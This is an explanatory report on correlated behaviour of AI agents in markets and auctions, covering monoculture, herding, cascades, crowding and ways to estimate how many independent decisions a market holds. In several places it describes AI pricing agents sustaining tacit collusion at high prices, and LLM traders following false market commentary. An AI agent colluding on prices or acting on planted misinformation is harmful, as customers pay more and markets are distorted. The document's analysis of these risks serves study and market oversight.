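# Correlated behaviour of AI agents in markets and auctions

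## What correlated behaviour is and which markets it affects

Correlated behaviour in a market means that participants' decisions move together more than independent decisions would, whatever the cause. Human traders and firms have always shown some of it. It matters more now that software agents bid, trade, set prices or shop for their owners, because many of them run on the same few models, read the same data and act within seconds of one another. Three invented cases show the main ways this can go wrong.

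A shop puts 100 units of a new games console on sale at noon. Its capacity, the number of units or requests it can serve in one round, is 100. Three hundred people have asked a shopping agent for a good console under $500. The agents read the same reviews, all choose the new console and place 300 orders. Two hundred buyers go without, though some would have been just as happy with a rival console that stayed in stock all afternoon. The rival's maker also loses sales.

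Suppose AI agents manage the investments of several thousand savers. A bad inflation figure comes out one morning, and most of the agents sell the same shares before lunch. The price falls further than the news justifies. Sellers get less than they would have if the sales had been spread over a week, and people who did nothing also lose, such as those who borrowed against the same shares.

In the last example, two online shops sell identical headphones that cost each shop $60, and each shop's pricing agent charges $100. Either agent could win nearly every customer by charging $98, but month after month neither does. Customers therefore pay more than they would under competition, and both shops earn more.

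The crowding and the selling hurt the owners of shopping and portfolio agents, so these owners have some reason to want them fixed. The headphone shops have no such reason, so a supervisor cannot leave that problem to them. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a research bulletin of the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) similarly contrast pricing algorithms, which gain from coordinating, with investors who make one another worse off by all rushing to withdraw from a fund.

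### Four kinds of correlated behaviour

A record of the trades on the morning of the sell-off would look much the same under several different causes, and the remedies differ. Four kinds of correlated behaviour need separate names:

- Common response: agents act alike because they share a model, data or a rule, without watching one another. The console orders are a pure case. The sell-off is one too if every agent simply read the inflation figure in the same way.
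- Herding: an agent sets aside its own information to follow what others do. A portfolio agent herds if its own analysis favoured holding the shares and it sold because others were selling.
- Cascade: each action, or the price move it causes, triggers the next. Suppose some agents have an instruction to sell after a fall of 5%. The first sales push the price down by 5%, those instructions take effect, and the new sales push the price to the level at which the next group sells. Nobody in this chain needs to imitate anybody.
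- Tacit collusion: rivals sustain prices or bids that favour them jointly, without an agreement. Each headphone agent stays at $100 because a cut would bring a cut in return.

One can tell these cases apart by imagining that the agents no longer see one another's actions or the resulting prices. The 300 console orders would arrive as before. Herding would end because the agents would have nothing to follow, and a cascade would stop after its first step. The headphone agents could no longer notice a price cut and respond to it.

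*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody can deduce it from the parts alone. By that definition, common response is hardly emergent, because anyone who tests one shopping agent on its own knows roughly what its copies will do. Herding, cascades and tacit collusion appear only when agents run together, and they take more work to test for.

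Real episodes mix these kinds of correlated behaviour, and a common response can cause the first wave of sales while a cascade causes the rest. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, writes that high-frequency traders amplified the American Flash Crash of May 2010 as willing buyers and sellers disappeared, but did not start it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, put the loss at about $1 trillion within 15 minutes.

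Prices that stay high together are the hardest to classify. The sellers may just be responding to the same costs and demand, as *AI 定價不能成為聯手漲價的掩護*, an editorial in the Taiwanese business daily 經濟日報, points out. They may also have an ordinary illegal agreement that software carries out. The editorial cites a 2016 British case in which the competition authority found that two Amazon sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other and had used repricing software to keep to the agreement. A third possibility is spurious collusion, in which prices or bids look collusive because an algorithm failed to find a better action, even though no rival would have punished it for trying one.

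Correlation also stops individual mistakes from cancelling out, as markets usually rely on them to do. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random, except that they could not trade at a loss. Their market still achieved nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as a market of human traders. But that result assumes that errors are independent, as Aldridge notes, and agents that run the same model may make the same errors. According to Hadfield and Koh, AI shoppers' mistakes do not distort prices if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average zero.

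If 1,000 agents each misjudge the value of a product by $10, independently and with equal chances of being too high or too low, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 32 cents ($10 divided by the square root of 1,000). If all 1,000 are copies that make the same mistake, the average is off by $10. Researchers use the term monoculture for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar models. The effective number of decision-makers is the number of fully independent agents whose average decision would vary as much as that of the real population. In a monoculture, this number can be far lower than the number of accounts.

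### Equilibrium, auctions and the order book

Judging whether a price is too high requires a benchmark. The usual benchmark starts from a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, suppose two sellers offer a good that costs them $6, and each can charge $9 or $10. In every round, 100 buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

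- If both charge $10, each earns 50 × $4 = $200.
- If one charges $9 and the other $10, the cheaper seller earns 100 × $3 = $300 and the other earns nothing.
- If both charge $9, each earns 50 × $3 = $150.

Whatever the rival charges, a seller earns more in a single round by charging $9, so the Nash equilibrium is for both to charge $9. Economists measure collusion against the competitive benchmark, which is the price or bid in the single-round Nash equilibrium, here $9. Both sellers would prefer that they both charge $10, and repeated rounds can keep them there. A seller that undercuts gains an extra $100 once, but if the rival responds by charging $9 permanently, the seller earns $50 less in every later round.

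Auctions have their own benchmarks. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and a bidder that values an item at $10 should bid $10. Aldridge gives the reasoning, which goes back to William Vickrey's 1961 work. The winner's own bid never sets the price it pays, so a lower bid can only lose profitable purchases and a higher bid can only win unprofitable ones. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder pays its own bid, so bidding $10 would leave no profit, and the best bid depends on what rivals do. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10, the Nash equilibrium is for each to bid half its value. Bidders who collude bid below these benchmarks, at the seller's expense.

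Most stock exchanges use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell at stated prices. The exchange immediately matches each incoming order with the best-priced offer on the other side. If several offers have the same price, the one that arrived first is matched first. Suppose the offers to buy are 200 shares at $99, 300 at $98 and 500 at $97. One agent that sells 200 shares receives $99 for each. If five identical agents each sell 200 shares at the same moment, they use up all three offers and receive an average of $97.70 per share. A sixth agent finds no buyer at $97 until somebody places a new offer.

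### Q-learning agents and LLM agents

Much of the research on collusion uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and usually takes the best one. From time to time it tries another action at random. The estimate, written Q(s, a), stands for the total future profit from taking action a in situation s. In a pricing market s might be the two prices of the previous round and a the agent's next price. After each round the algorithm corrects the estimate for the action it took:

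new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action available there. The learning rate α and the discount factor γ are both between 0 and 1. α sets how much each experience changes the estimate, and γ sets how much weight future profit gets.

In the two-seller example, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, both agents charged $10 in the last round, and one agent's estimate for cutting to $9 is 1,800. It cuts, the rival stays at $10, and the agent earns 300. If its best estimate in the new situation is 1,500, the value of earning 150 in every round from then on, the bracket is 300 + 0.9 × 1,500 = 1,650. The new estimate for cutting is then 0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × 1,650 = 1,785. The cut earned the highest profit available in a single round, but its estimate fell because it led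 to a situation with low prices. Staying at $10 together would be worth 2,000.

The rule changes only the estimate for the action just taken, so an action that did badly a few times early on can keep a low estimate and go untried for a long time, even if it has become the better choice. Spurious collusion can start this way.

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) makes its decision from a written prompt, which may contain the goal, the current prices and a history of earlier rounds. Unlike a Q-learning agent, it does not need thousands of rounds of practice and normally keeps no table of values. LLM agents may be alike from the first round because they share a model, whereas any likeness between Q-learning agents develops through similar experience in the same market. But Anand and colleagues found that identical LLM investors with identical instructions disagreed where economic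 theory allowed two outcomes.

### How far agents are in use in late 2026

Older numerical algorithms still do nearly all the automated work by volume. LLM agents have become available to very many people within a few months, but few people yet let them make decisions on their own.

Automated bidding is routine in advertising auctions. The advertiser states a budget and a goal, and software computes a bid for each auction while a web page loads. A common method, budget pacing, scales bids by a multiplier so that a fixed budget lasts over many auctions. If a slot is worth $2 to the advertiser and the current multiplier is 0.6, the software bids $1.20. It lowers the multiplier when the budget is running out too fast. An LLM can help plan a campaign, but it is a slow and expensive way to compute millions of bids.

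Securities trading has also relied on algorithms for many years. Anand and colleagues, citing a 2025 report by Foucault and others, attribute 60 to 70% of stock trading by volume in the United States and other large markets to algorithms based on machine learning. This figure is probably safer to read as covering all automated trading, since an outsider can hardly tell a program that learns from one that follows fixed rules.

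LLM agents reached ordinary investors on a large scale only in 2026. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the American broker Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers at the end of September. Customers write instructions in plain English and can choose to approve each trade. More than 150,000 of them, about 0.5%, had already opened agent accounts through a more technical tool introduced in the spring. The demonstration offered three models from two companies, and Robinhood made the cheapest one free until the end of the year, which gives customers a reason to pick the same model. Roberts raises the hypothetical possibility of agents moving into or out of an asset together.

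The article also reports that agents are "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. iProUP's *Bróker global habilita agentes de IA que pueden operar e invertir* (2026) describes a near-identical figure as daily uses of AI tools, so it should not be read as a count of trades. Interactive Brokers, a global broker, followed in October with a service that lets a connected AI submit orders within a separate part of the client's account without the client approving each one.

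Algorithms already set retail prices on digital platforms, and Hadfield and Koh cite German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017, as evidence from a real market. Some sellers use pricing software from the same supplier. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued one such supplier, the rent-pricing company RealPage, over its use of landlords' confidential data. The department proposed a settlement in November 2025, but 經濟日報 stresses that this does not mean a court has found the practice illegal. LLM agents that set prices by themselves have so far appeared mainly in simulated markets.

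Published figures are easiest to misread for shopping, because they mix two activities. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, separate assistance, in which an AI recommends products and the consumer chooses, from delegation, in which an agent selects the product and the consumer at most approves the purchase. Assistance is common. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) records a 91% rise in AI traffic to American retail sites, but this measures visits rather than purchases. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week to Cyber Monday. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports that this estimate rests partly on market assumptions and that only 8% of the consumers in Salesforce's survey had let an AI buy for them.

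Purchases delegated to AI agents are growing from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the fraud-prevention company's own merchant network, reports 197 times as many orders by agents as in the previous year's peak season. Accertify, a competitor, saw such orders at 55% of the retailers it studied, but they made up well under 1% of purchases, according to the Turkish news report *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. The same report says that agents' spending through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, rose by 95% from the previous Friday to Black Friday, while all American online retail spending more than tripled, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. If Link is typical, agents' share of online spending fell over that week.

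Some retailers restrict purchases by AI agents. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) reports that bot blockers stopped several purchases when Reuters had Muse, Meta's shopping agent, buy presents in November, and that Amazon bars outside agents from its site. Walmart, by contrast, lets customers use Muse to shop within spending limits through its gateway for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

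Agent orders are still few, and most come from a handful of products. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the week before Black Friday, Muse placed 51% of the agent orders on Forter's network, Grok about 21% and ChatGPT about 18%. Together they placed about 90%. A limited release that attracts mostly agents could run into the console problem long before agents matter to retail as a whole.

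### The order of work

Most of the evidence on harm comes from simulations and laboratory experiments, often with a few agents and simple rules, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Someone who designs or supervises a particular market can still proceed step by step.

Whoever sets a market's rules first has to estimate how alike the agents are, since a thousand accounts on one model may make very few independent decisions. They then have to identify the harm the market is exposed to: crowding in a shop with limited stock, simultaneous selling on an exchange, or collusion in a market with few sellers or bidders. It makes sense to choose rules only after this, because a measure against one harm can worsen another. For example, publishing every price quickly helps buyers compare, but it also helps colluding sellers notice a price cut. Monitoring has to continue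 once the rules are in place, because a single update by a model's developer can change the behaviour of thousands of agents overnight.

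## Estimating how many independent decisions a market contains

The number of independent decisions in a market depends mainly on the average correlation between the decisions of two randomly chosen agents. The calculation is simple, but measuring the correlation is much harder because nearly all published measurements come from simulated shops, simulated markets and test questions rather than from agents that spend real money.

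### Where likeness comes from

The most obvious source of correlated decisions is a shared foundation model, the general-purpose model that developers build agents on. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) rates the risk of monoculture highest when agents share a model, but lists reasons why different models may also be alike. They have similar internal designs, they learn from overlapping text such as Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), and their developers refine them in similar ways, for instance with human ratings of their answers. Two companies' models can therefore make the same mistake even if neither company copied the other.

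Other sources of correlation have little to do with the model. If every portfolio agent reads the same news service, one wrong headline reaches them all. Customers who ask for "a good stapler", with no budget or brand, all leave the choice to the model's own preferences. A common risk rule, such as an instruction to sell when volatility rises, can make agents on different models sell together. Starting positions also matter. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, note that the traders in their simulated market began with the same cash and shares, and so reached their limits at similar times whichever model they used.

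It helps to identify which step makes the agents' decisions similar. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio and another that acts as chief investment officer. The 21 agents use different conventional optimisation methods, so their portfolios differ even if one language model runs them all. But the agents also review one another's portfolios, and a shared model may make the same error in every review. The paper suggests rerunning the system with a mix of models to see whether the result changes.

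### From correlation to an effective number

Suppose N agents each decide whether to buy one unit of a product, and each buys with probability q. Count a purchase as 1 and no purchase as 0. One agent's decision then has variance q(1 − q). If the decisions of two agents have correlation r over many occasions, such as different days, their covariance is r × q(1 − q). The variance of a total is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs, of which there are N(N − 1). So

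variance of total demand = N q(1 − q) + N(N − 1) r q(1 − q) = N q(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If some pairs are more alike than others, r is the average over all pairs.

If 1,000 agents each buy one unit with probability 0.1, expected demand is 100 units, whatever the correlation between their decisions. With independent decisions, the variance is 90 and the standard deviation about 9 units, so a seller who stocks 130 will almost never run out. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 90 × 200.8, or about 18,000, and the standard deviation is 134 units. The seller will get hardly any orders on many days and several hundred on a few.

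The effective number of decision-makers follows from the same formula. Dividing the total by N gives the average decision, whose variance is q(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. The average of n independent agents has variance q(1 − q)/n. The two are equal when

n = N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

As N grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Adding more agents averages out their individual differences, but not what their decisions have in common.

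| Number of agents | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

Nobody comparing two agents would notice a correlation of 0.01 between their decisions, but a million agents with that pairwise correlation are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

### A worked estimate for investment advice

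Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applies this reasoning to AI agents that manage the portfolios of retail investors. Kohli's estimate needs three inputs:

- Provider concentration, H, is the sum of the squared market shares of the model providers. It equals the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider.
- The cross-model share, c, is the part of the variation in a model's views that is common to all providers' models.
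- The client-specific share, h, is the part of the variation in an agent's views that comes from the individual client's circumstances.

Two clients' agents can agree only through the part that is not client-specific, 1 − h. If the clients use the same provider, all of that part is common to them. If they use different providers, only the fraction c is. The average correlation is therefore

r = (1 − h)[H + (1 − H)c]

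With H = 0.66, c = 0.48 and h = 0.4, the square bracket is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.48 = 0.82, r is 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.49, and 1/r is about 2.0. The views of millions of clients would then vary as much as those of about two independent investors. With H = 0.28, the result is 2.7. Even if every client had a different provider, making H practically zero, the result would be only 3.5, because the models would still share the cross-model part.

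The provider shares are measured, but not from data on portfolios or their sizes. The figure of 0.66 comes from worldwide use of AI chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%, and 0.28 comes from companies' spending on access to models. Kohli thinks 0.66 may be too low, since several consumer products run on the same underlying model.

The cross-model share comes from the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, which covered only seven models. As an alternative, Kohli uses 0.78, the correlation Chen and others found in 2024 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. This value would lower the first result from 2.0 to 1.8.

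Nobody has measured the client-specific share. Kohli gives no source for 0.4 and tries values from 0.2 to 0.9 elsewhere in the paper. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Provider concentration H | Effective number if h = 0.4 | Effective number if h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.28 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

Kohli also checked the formula with simulated agents and got 1.98, where the formula predicts 2.01. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test the inputs. At present, the estimate can't be narrowed much beyond a range of roughly two to ten independent decisions. Even ten is very few for a market with millions of clients, and the number would be much larger only if clients' circumstances explained nearly everything their agents do.

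### What shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and let three models buy from it. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings for one type of product in shuffled positions, and the prompt asked for something that would suit a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it in about 25%. The agents never chose staplers from Amazon Basics or Arrow.

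Position on the page also mattered. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The exact percentages go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially and the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

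Purchases can be concentrated on one product without being correlated. If every copy of Claude chose the Fitbit 45% of the time, independently of the other copies, 10,000 orders would include about 4,500 Fitbits, give or take 50, and the maker could easily plan for that. Correlation arises when something that all the copies see changes their choices together.

One such thing is an "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop can award to a product. For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, Allouah and colleagues estimate that the badge raises the figure to 42.6% with Gemini, 24.3% with Claude and 19.9% with GPT-4.1. Suppose a shop shows the badge on half of all days, and that the copies of a model otherwise decide independently. The covariance between two copies is then the variance of the purchase probability from day to day. For Gemini, the probability is 0.426 on days with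 the badge and 0.10 on days without it, which gives a variance of 0.027. The average probability is 0.263, so q(1 − q) is 0.194, and r is 0.027/0.194, or 0.14. A large number of Gemini shoppers would therefore count as about 7 independent ones. The badge affects GPT-4.1 less, so a large number of its shoppers would count as about 50.

Differences in what customers want should, in principle, make their agents' decisions more independent. In *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank chargers, robot vacuums and pet leashes for three kinds of shopper: one on a tight budget, one who wanted value for money and one who wanted premium goods. They collected 32,400 ranked lists and gave each product a score for every combination of provider and shopper. In sets of ten products that they had not used to calculate the scores,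 the highest-scoring product was the AI's first choice in 78.8% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing. Three personas only crudely represent real customers, but the result suggests that personalisation adds few independent decisions if it only sorts people into a few types, because the agents remain highly predictable within each type.

### How alike models' errors and trades are

The rate at which two models agree can mislead, because two accurate models agree mostly by being right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across more than 350 models the figure was roughly 60%, according to Ross and colleagues. On a question with four options, errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones would match only a third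 of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which alone would raise the figure above a third. The reason makes little difference in a market, since agents that fall for the same tempting error still act alike.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even greater similarity in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. The three models together are therefore equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters by the formula above. The correlation stayed just as high when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

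The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range it takes from work published in 2014. The comparison may be misleading because, on yes-or-no questions, part of every forecaster's error comes from how surprising the outcome was, which all forecasters share. A fair comparison would need people who answered the same 568 questions.

For trading, the main evidence is an experiment by Ross and colleagues, the source of Kohli's figure of 0.48. They presented seven LLMs with 64 market situations that varied in recent price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between the share's price and its fundamental value, and averaged five answers per model and situation. Trading on the price gap pushes the price towards its correct level, so they removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained and compared the remainder across the 21 possible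 pairs of models. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models would not bring it below 0.010, and dividing 0.010 by 0.021 gives the correlation of 0.48. Seven models with that correlation count as about 1.8 independent ones.

This number probably overstates the correlation between individual trades, because averaging five answers removes much of the random variation that would make real agents differ when each acts only once. It also includes more than shared mistakes, since the remainder still contains reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, and some of those reactions may be sensible.

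Using models from different companies probably reduces correlation somewhat, though Kohli's formula shows why the gain may be small. Kim and colleagues found substantially more correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider and conclude that a wider choice of providers does not address the main cause of correlation. Kim and colleagues have the better evidence on this point. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies, so only three of their 21 pairs can have shared a provider, and a test on so few pairs could easily miss a real difference.

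### Why a better shared model can make everyone worse off

Both studies found that more capable models resemble one another more. This is awkward for a market designer, because every participant has a reason to choose the most capable model available. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed this conflict in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), before LLM agents were widely used. According to Ross and colleagues' summary, they proved that when participants share one algorithm, correlated errors can reduce total welfare even if that algorithm is better than the alternatives when judged on its own.

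In a hypothetical market, 100 good applicants look for work at two employers. Half apply to each employer first, and anyone rejected then applies to the other. Human recruiters at the two firms each wrongly reject 25% of good applicants, independently of each other. A screening algorithm wrongly rejects only 10%, but it rejects the same ten people at both firms.

- If both employers rely on recruiters, they hire about 94 of the applicants, 47 each.
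- If one of them switches to the algorithm, it hires 56 and the other hires 41.
- If both use the algorithm, they hire 90, or 45 each.

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so the Nash equilibrium is for both to adopt it. Both then hire fewer good people than they did with their less accurate recruiters. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudged used to get a fresh assessment from the other, but a shared algorithm repeats the same assessment. The largest number of applicants, between 97 and 98, find work when only one employer uses the algorithm.

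### Running the estimate on one's own market

Someone who runs a market can estimate the correlation before agents arrive in large numbers:

1. Collect a few hundred situations that agents will meet, such as product pages, price histories or days of news. Include some unusual ones.
2. Run every model with a meaningful market share on exactly the same situations, many times each, with prompts that real customers have written.
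3. For each model, work out how the probability of buying varies from one situation to the next. The variance of that probability, divided by q(1 − q), is the correlation between two copies, as in the badge example. For two different models, use the covariance of their probabilities and divide by the square root of the product of their two q(1 − q) values.
4. Average over all pairs of agents, weighted by the models' market shares, and divide 1 by the result.

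Step 3 can overestimate correlation when there are only a few runs per situation, because chance variation in the observed purchase rates looks like correlation. With ten runs per situation, completely independent agents would appear to have a correlation of about 0.1, and thus an effective number of 10. Comparing individual runs with each other, and excluding comparisons of a run with itself, avoids this error.

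Kohli also derives a different estimate, which uses trading records once the market is running. Each account's daily net purchases are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, then added up over all N accounts. The effective number is N² divided by the average of the squared daily total. For example, if 10,000 accounts produce an average squared total of 20 million, the effective number is 100 million/20 million, or 5. A year of 250 trading days gives a margin of error of about 9%, if one day's trading does not depend on the previous day's. The calculation needs only totals, so several platforms could combine their figures without revealing any client's trades.

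Test runs in which the agents cannot see one another measure only common response, whereas trading records also reflect herding and cascades. If correlation is much higher in the records than in the test runs, the agents are probably reacting to one another or to the price. The test runs may also have left out something the agents share, such as a risk rule that the broker applies after the model decides.

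Counting models is a poor substitute for either estimate. Copies of one model may act differently because their customers want different things or because the model's answers are partly random. The identical investors in the ECB experiment disagreed even with the same instructions. Two models from different companies, meanwhile, may react identically to the same headline. An average over ordinary days can also hide the few, usually more important, days when nearly all agents agree.

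A high correlation does not by itself show harm, because agreement can be useful when the agents agree on something correct. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with LLM traders that all ran on one model. The more LLM traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value, for each of the three models they tried.

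The researchers then gave every agent the same false market commentary, which claimed that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on the lower value. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap between price and true value reached five to seven times the gap in a market of random traders. Each setting had only three runs, and the experiment partly tested whether the agents would obey a bad instruction. Still, the agents shared a model in both markets, so the difference in outcome came from the information.

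Kohli's simulation supports the same caution, since market-wide selling in it depended on shared risk rules and hardly at all on provider concentration. Conversely, agents can do harm even when their choices are right. The console that sold out in the earlier example may well have been the best one on sale.

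## When agents crowd onto the same scarce good

Ordering the best console makes sense only if few enough other agents do the same. In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described this kind of problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, people decide separately whether to go. Each would rather go than stay at home, but only if the bar isn't too full. They can't ask one another, so each has to use attendance in earlier weeks to predict how full it will be.

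Suppose 100 people are considering going to a bar that has room for 60, and they all predict attendance by the same method. If the method predicts 40, all 100 go, and if it predicts 80, nobody goes, so any prediction becomes wrong when everyone acts on it. *AI-Farol* (2026) notes that pure deduction can't solve this problem, so agents have to learn from experience. In Arthur's model, they use various prediction rules. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that when attendance is low, more of these rules recommend going, and attendance rises again.

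Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to its simplest form in 1997 with the minority game, in which an odd number of agents each choose one of two options and those in the smaller group win. If all the agents follow the same fixed rule, they all end up in the majority and lose. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, summarise later work showing that simple adaptive agents can keep demand close to capacity if their strategies differ, whereas agents that reason alike swing between crowding and leaving supply unused. People aren't especially good at such games either. In laboratory experiments by Chmura and Pitz, attendance fluctuated and rarely settled at a Nash equilibrium.

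### Seven agents and two units

Seven electric cars share a station with two charging slots. In each round, each car's agent requests a slot with probability 2/7, so average demand equals the capacity of two. If more than two agents request a slot, the station serves two and turns the rest away.

| Requests in a round | Independent agents | Agents in lockstep | Slots used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 71% | 0 |
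| 1 | 27% | never | 1 |
| 2 | 32% | never | 2 |
| 3 to 6 | 32% | never | 2 |
| 7 | 0.02% | 29% | 2 |

Independent agents use about 1.54 slots on average (1 × 0.2656 + 2 × 0.6395) and exceed capacity in 32% of rounds. Agents in lockstep either all request a slot or all hold back, so they use only 0.57 slots on average (2 × 2/7), but they exceed capacity slightly less often, in 29% of rounds.

The frequency of overload therefore doesn't measure wasted supply. It is the share of rounds in which demand exceeded capacity, regardless of how large the excess was or how many slots stayed empty in the other rounds. If agents never made a request, it would be zero, even though every slot would stay empty. When the cars all make the same choice, each overload turns five of them away, and both slots are empty most of the time.

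Correlation widens the spread of demand in both directions. By the formula in the previous section, the variance rises from 1.4 with independent agents to 10 with agents in lockstep. Mori and Johnson argue that correlation therefore makes overload more likely. It does when four agents share two units, where lockstep raises the frequency of overload from 31% to 50%, but the example of the seven cars shows that it doesn't always.

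The two measures diverge further in a large market. If 300 shopping agents each independently order one of 100 consoles with probability 1/3, orders exceed stock in slightly under half of rounds, usually by only a few units, and the shop sells about 97 consoles on average. If the agents act in lockstep, orders exceed stock in a third of rounds and average sales are 33. A supervisor who looked only at how often orders exceeded stock would conclude that lockstep was better.

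The damage also depends on what happens in an overload. A shop with too many customers can still sell everything it has, but if too many devices transmit on one wireless channel, none of them may get through. If every overload blocked everyone, the seven independent agents would get 0.90 units of useful service per round and the agents in lockstep would get none.

### Do diversity and learning make crowding worse?

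Previous sections treated differences between agents as a protection. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, claims that when a resource is scarce, using different models and letting agents learn both increase overload. The experiment had capacities from 1 to 6 and seven agents, which ran on language models of 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose these models to represent software that runs on a car or a medical device without a connection to a data centre.

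An agent reached its decision in three steps:

1. Its model received a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and gave a probability for each possible next number.
2. A separate program added up the probabilities of all numbers that did not exceed capacity. The result, f, was the forecast probability that there would be room.
3. The agent made a request with probability p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f). Its disposition p ran from 1, which meant following the forecast, to 0, which meant doing the opposite.

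An agent scored +1 if it made a request and there was room, or if it held back and there was none. Otherwise it scored −1. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

- Level 1: identical agents that request independently with probability C/N, where C is capacity and N the number of agents.
- Level 2: identical models whose dispositions change through learning.
- Level 3: different models that always follow their forecasts.
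- Level 4: different models with dispositions that change through learning.
- Level 5: the same as level 4, but agents also form groups with others of similar disposition.

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and ran each of the other levels 20 times for 500 rounds at each capacity. Level 1 had the fewest overloads when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and levels 4 and 5 had the fewest when it was higher. The crossover stayed near half the number of agents with 11 and 15 agents.

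But level 1 has an advantage unrelated to its simplicity, because its designer built the capacity into the agents by setting their request probability to C/N. The agents at levels 3 to 5 never learn the capacity and have to use forecasts and feedback to reach a suitable amount of demand.

The dispositions at levels 4 and 5 explain much of the rest. They start evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. If all the models made the same forecast f, the average request probability would be 0.5 × f + 0.5 × (1 − f) = 0.5, whatever the forecast. Expected demand would be 3.5 whether there was one unit or six. Johnson does report that demand at level 5 stays around 3 to 4 when capacity is high. Seven fair coins produce nearly the same crossover without any language model:

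| Capacity | Overload if agents request with probability C/N | Overload if agents toss a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

At a capacity of 1, Johnson measured 91.5% overload at level 5, close to the 94% for coin flips. At a capacity of 6, coin flips almost never cause an overload, but they use only 3.5 units on average, compared with 5.7 for agents that know the capacity. The sophisticated agents' low overload when capacity is abundant may also reflect low demand more than good coordination.

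The five levels don't isolate the effect of diversity or learning. Level 3 has different models, unlike level 1, but its agents also use forecasts instead of a well-chosen probability. Level 4 adds learning, but also agents that do the opposite of what they forecast. Comparing levels 2 and 4 is more informative, since both include learning and only level 4 has different models. Level 2 did worst of all under scarcity, so diversity seems to have helped there.

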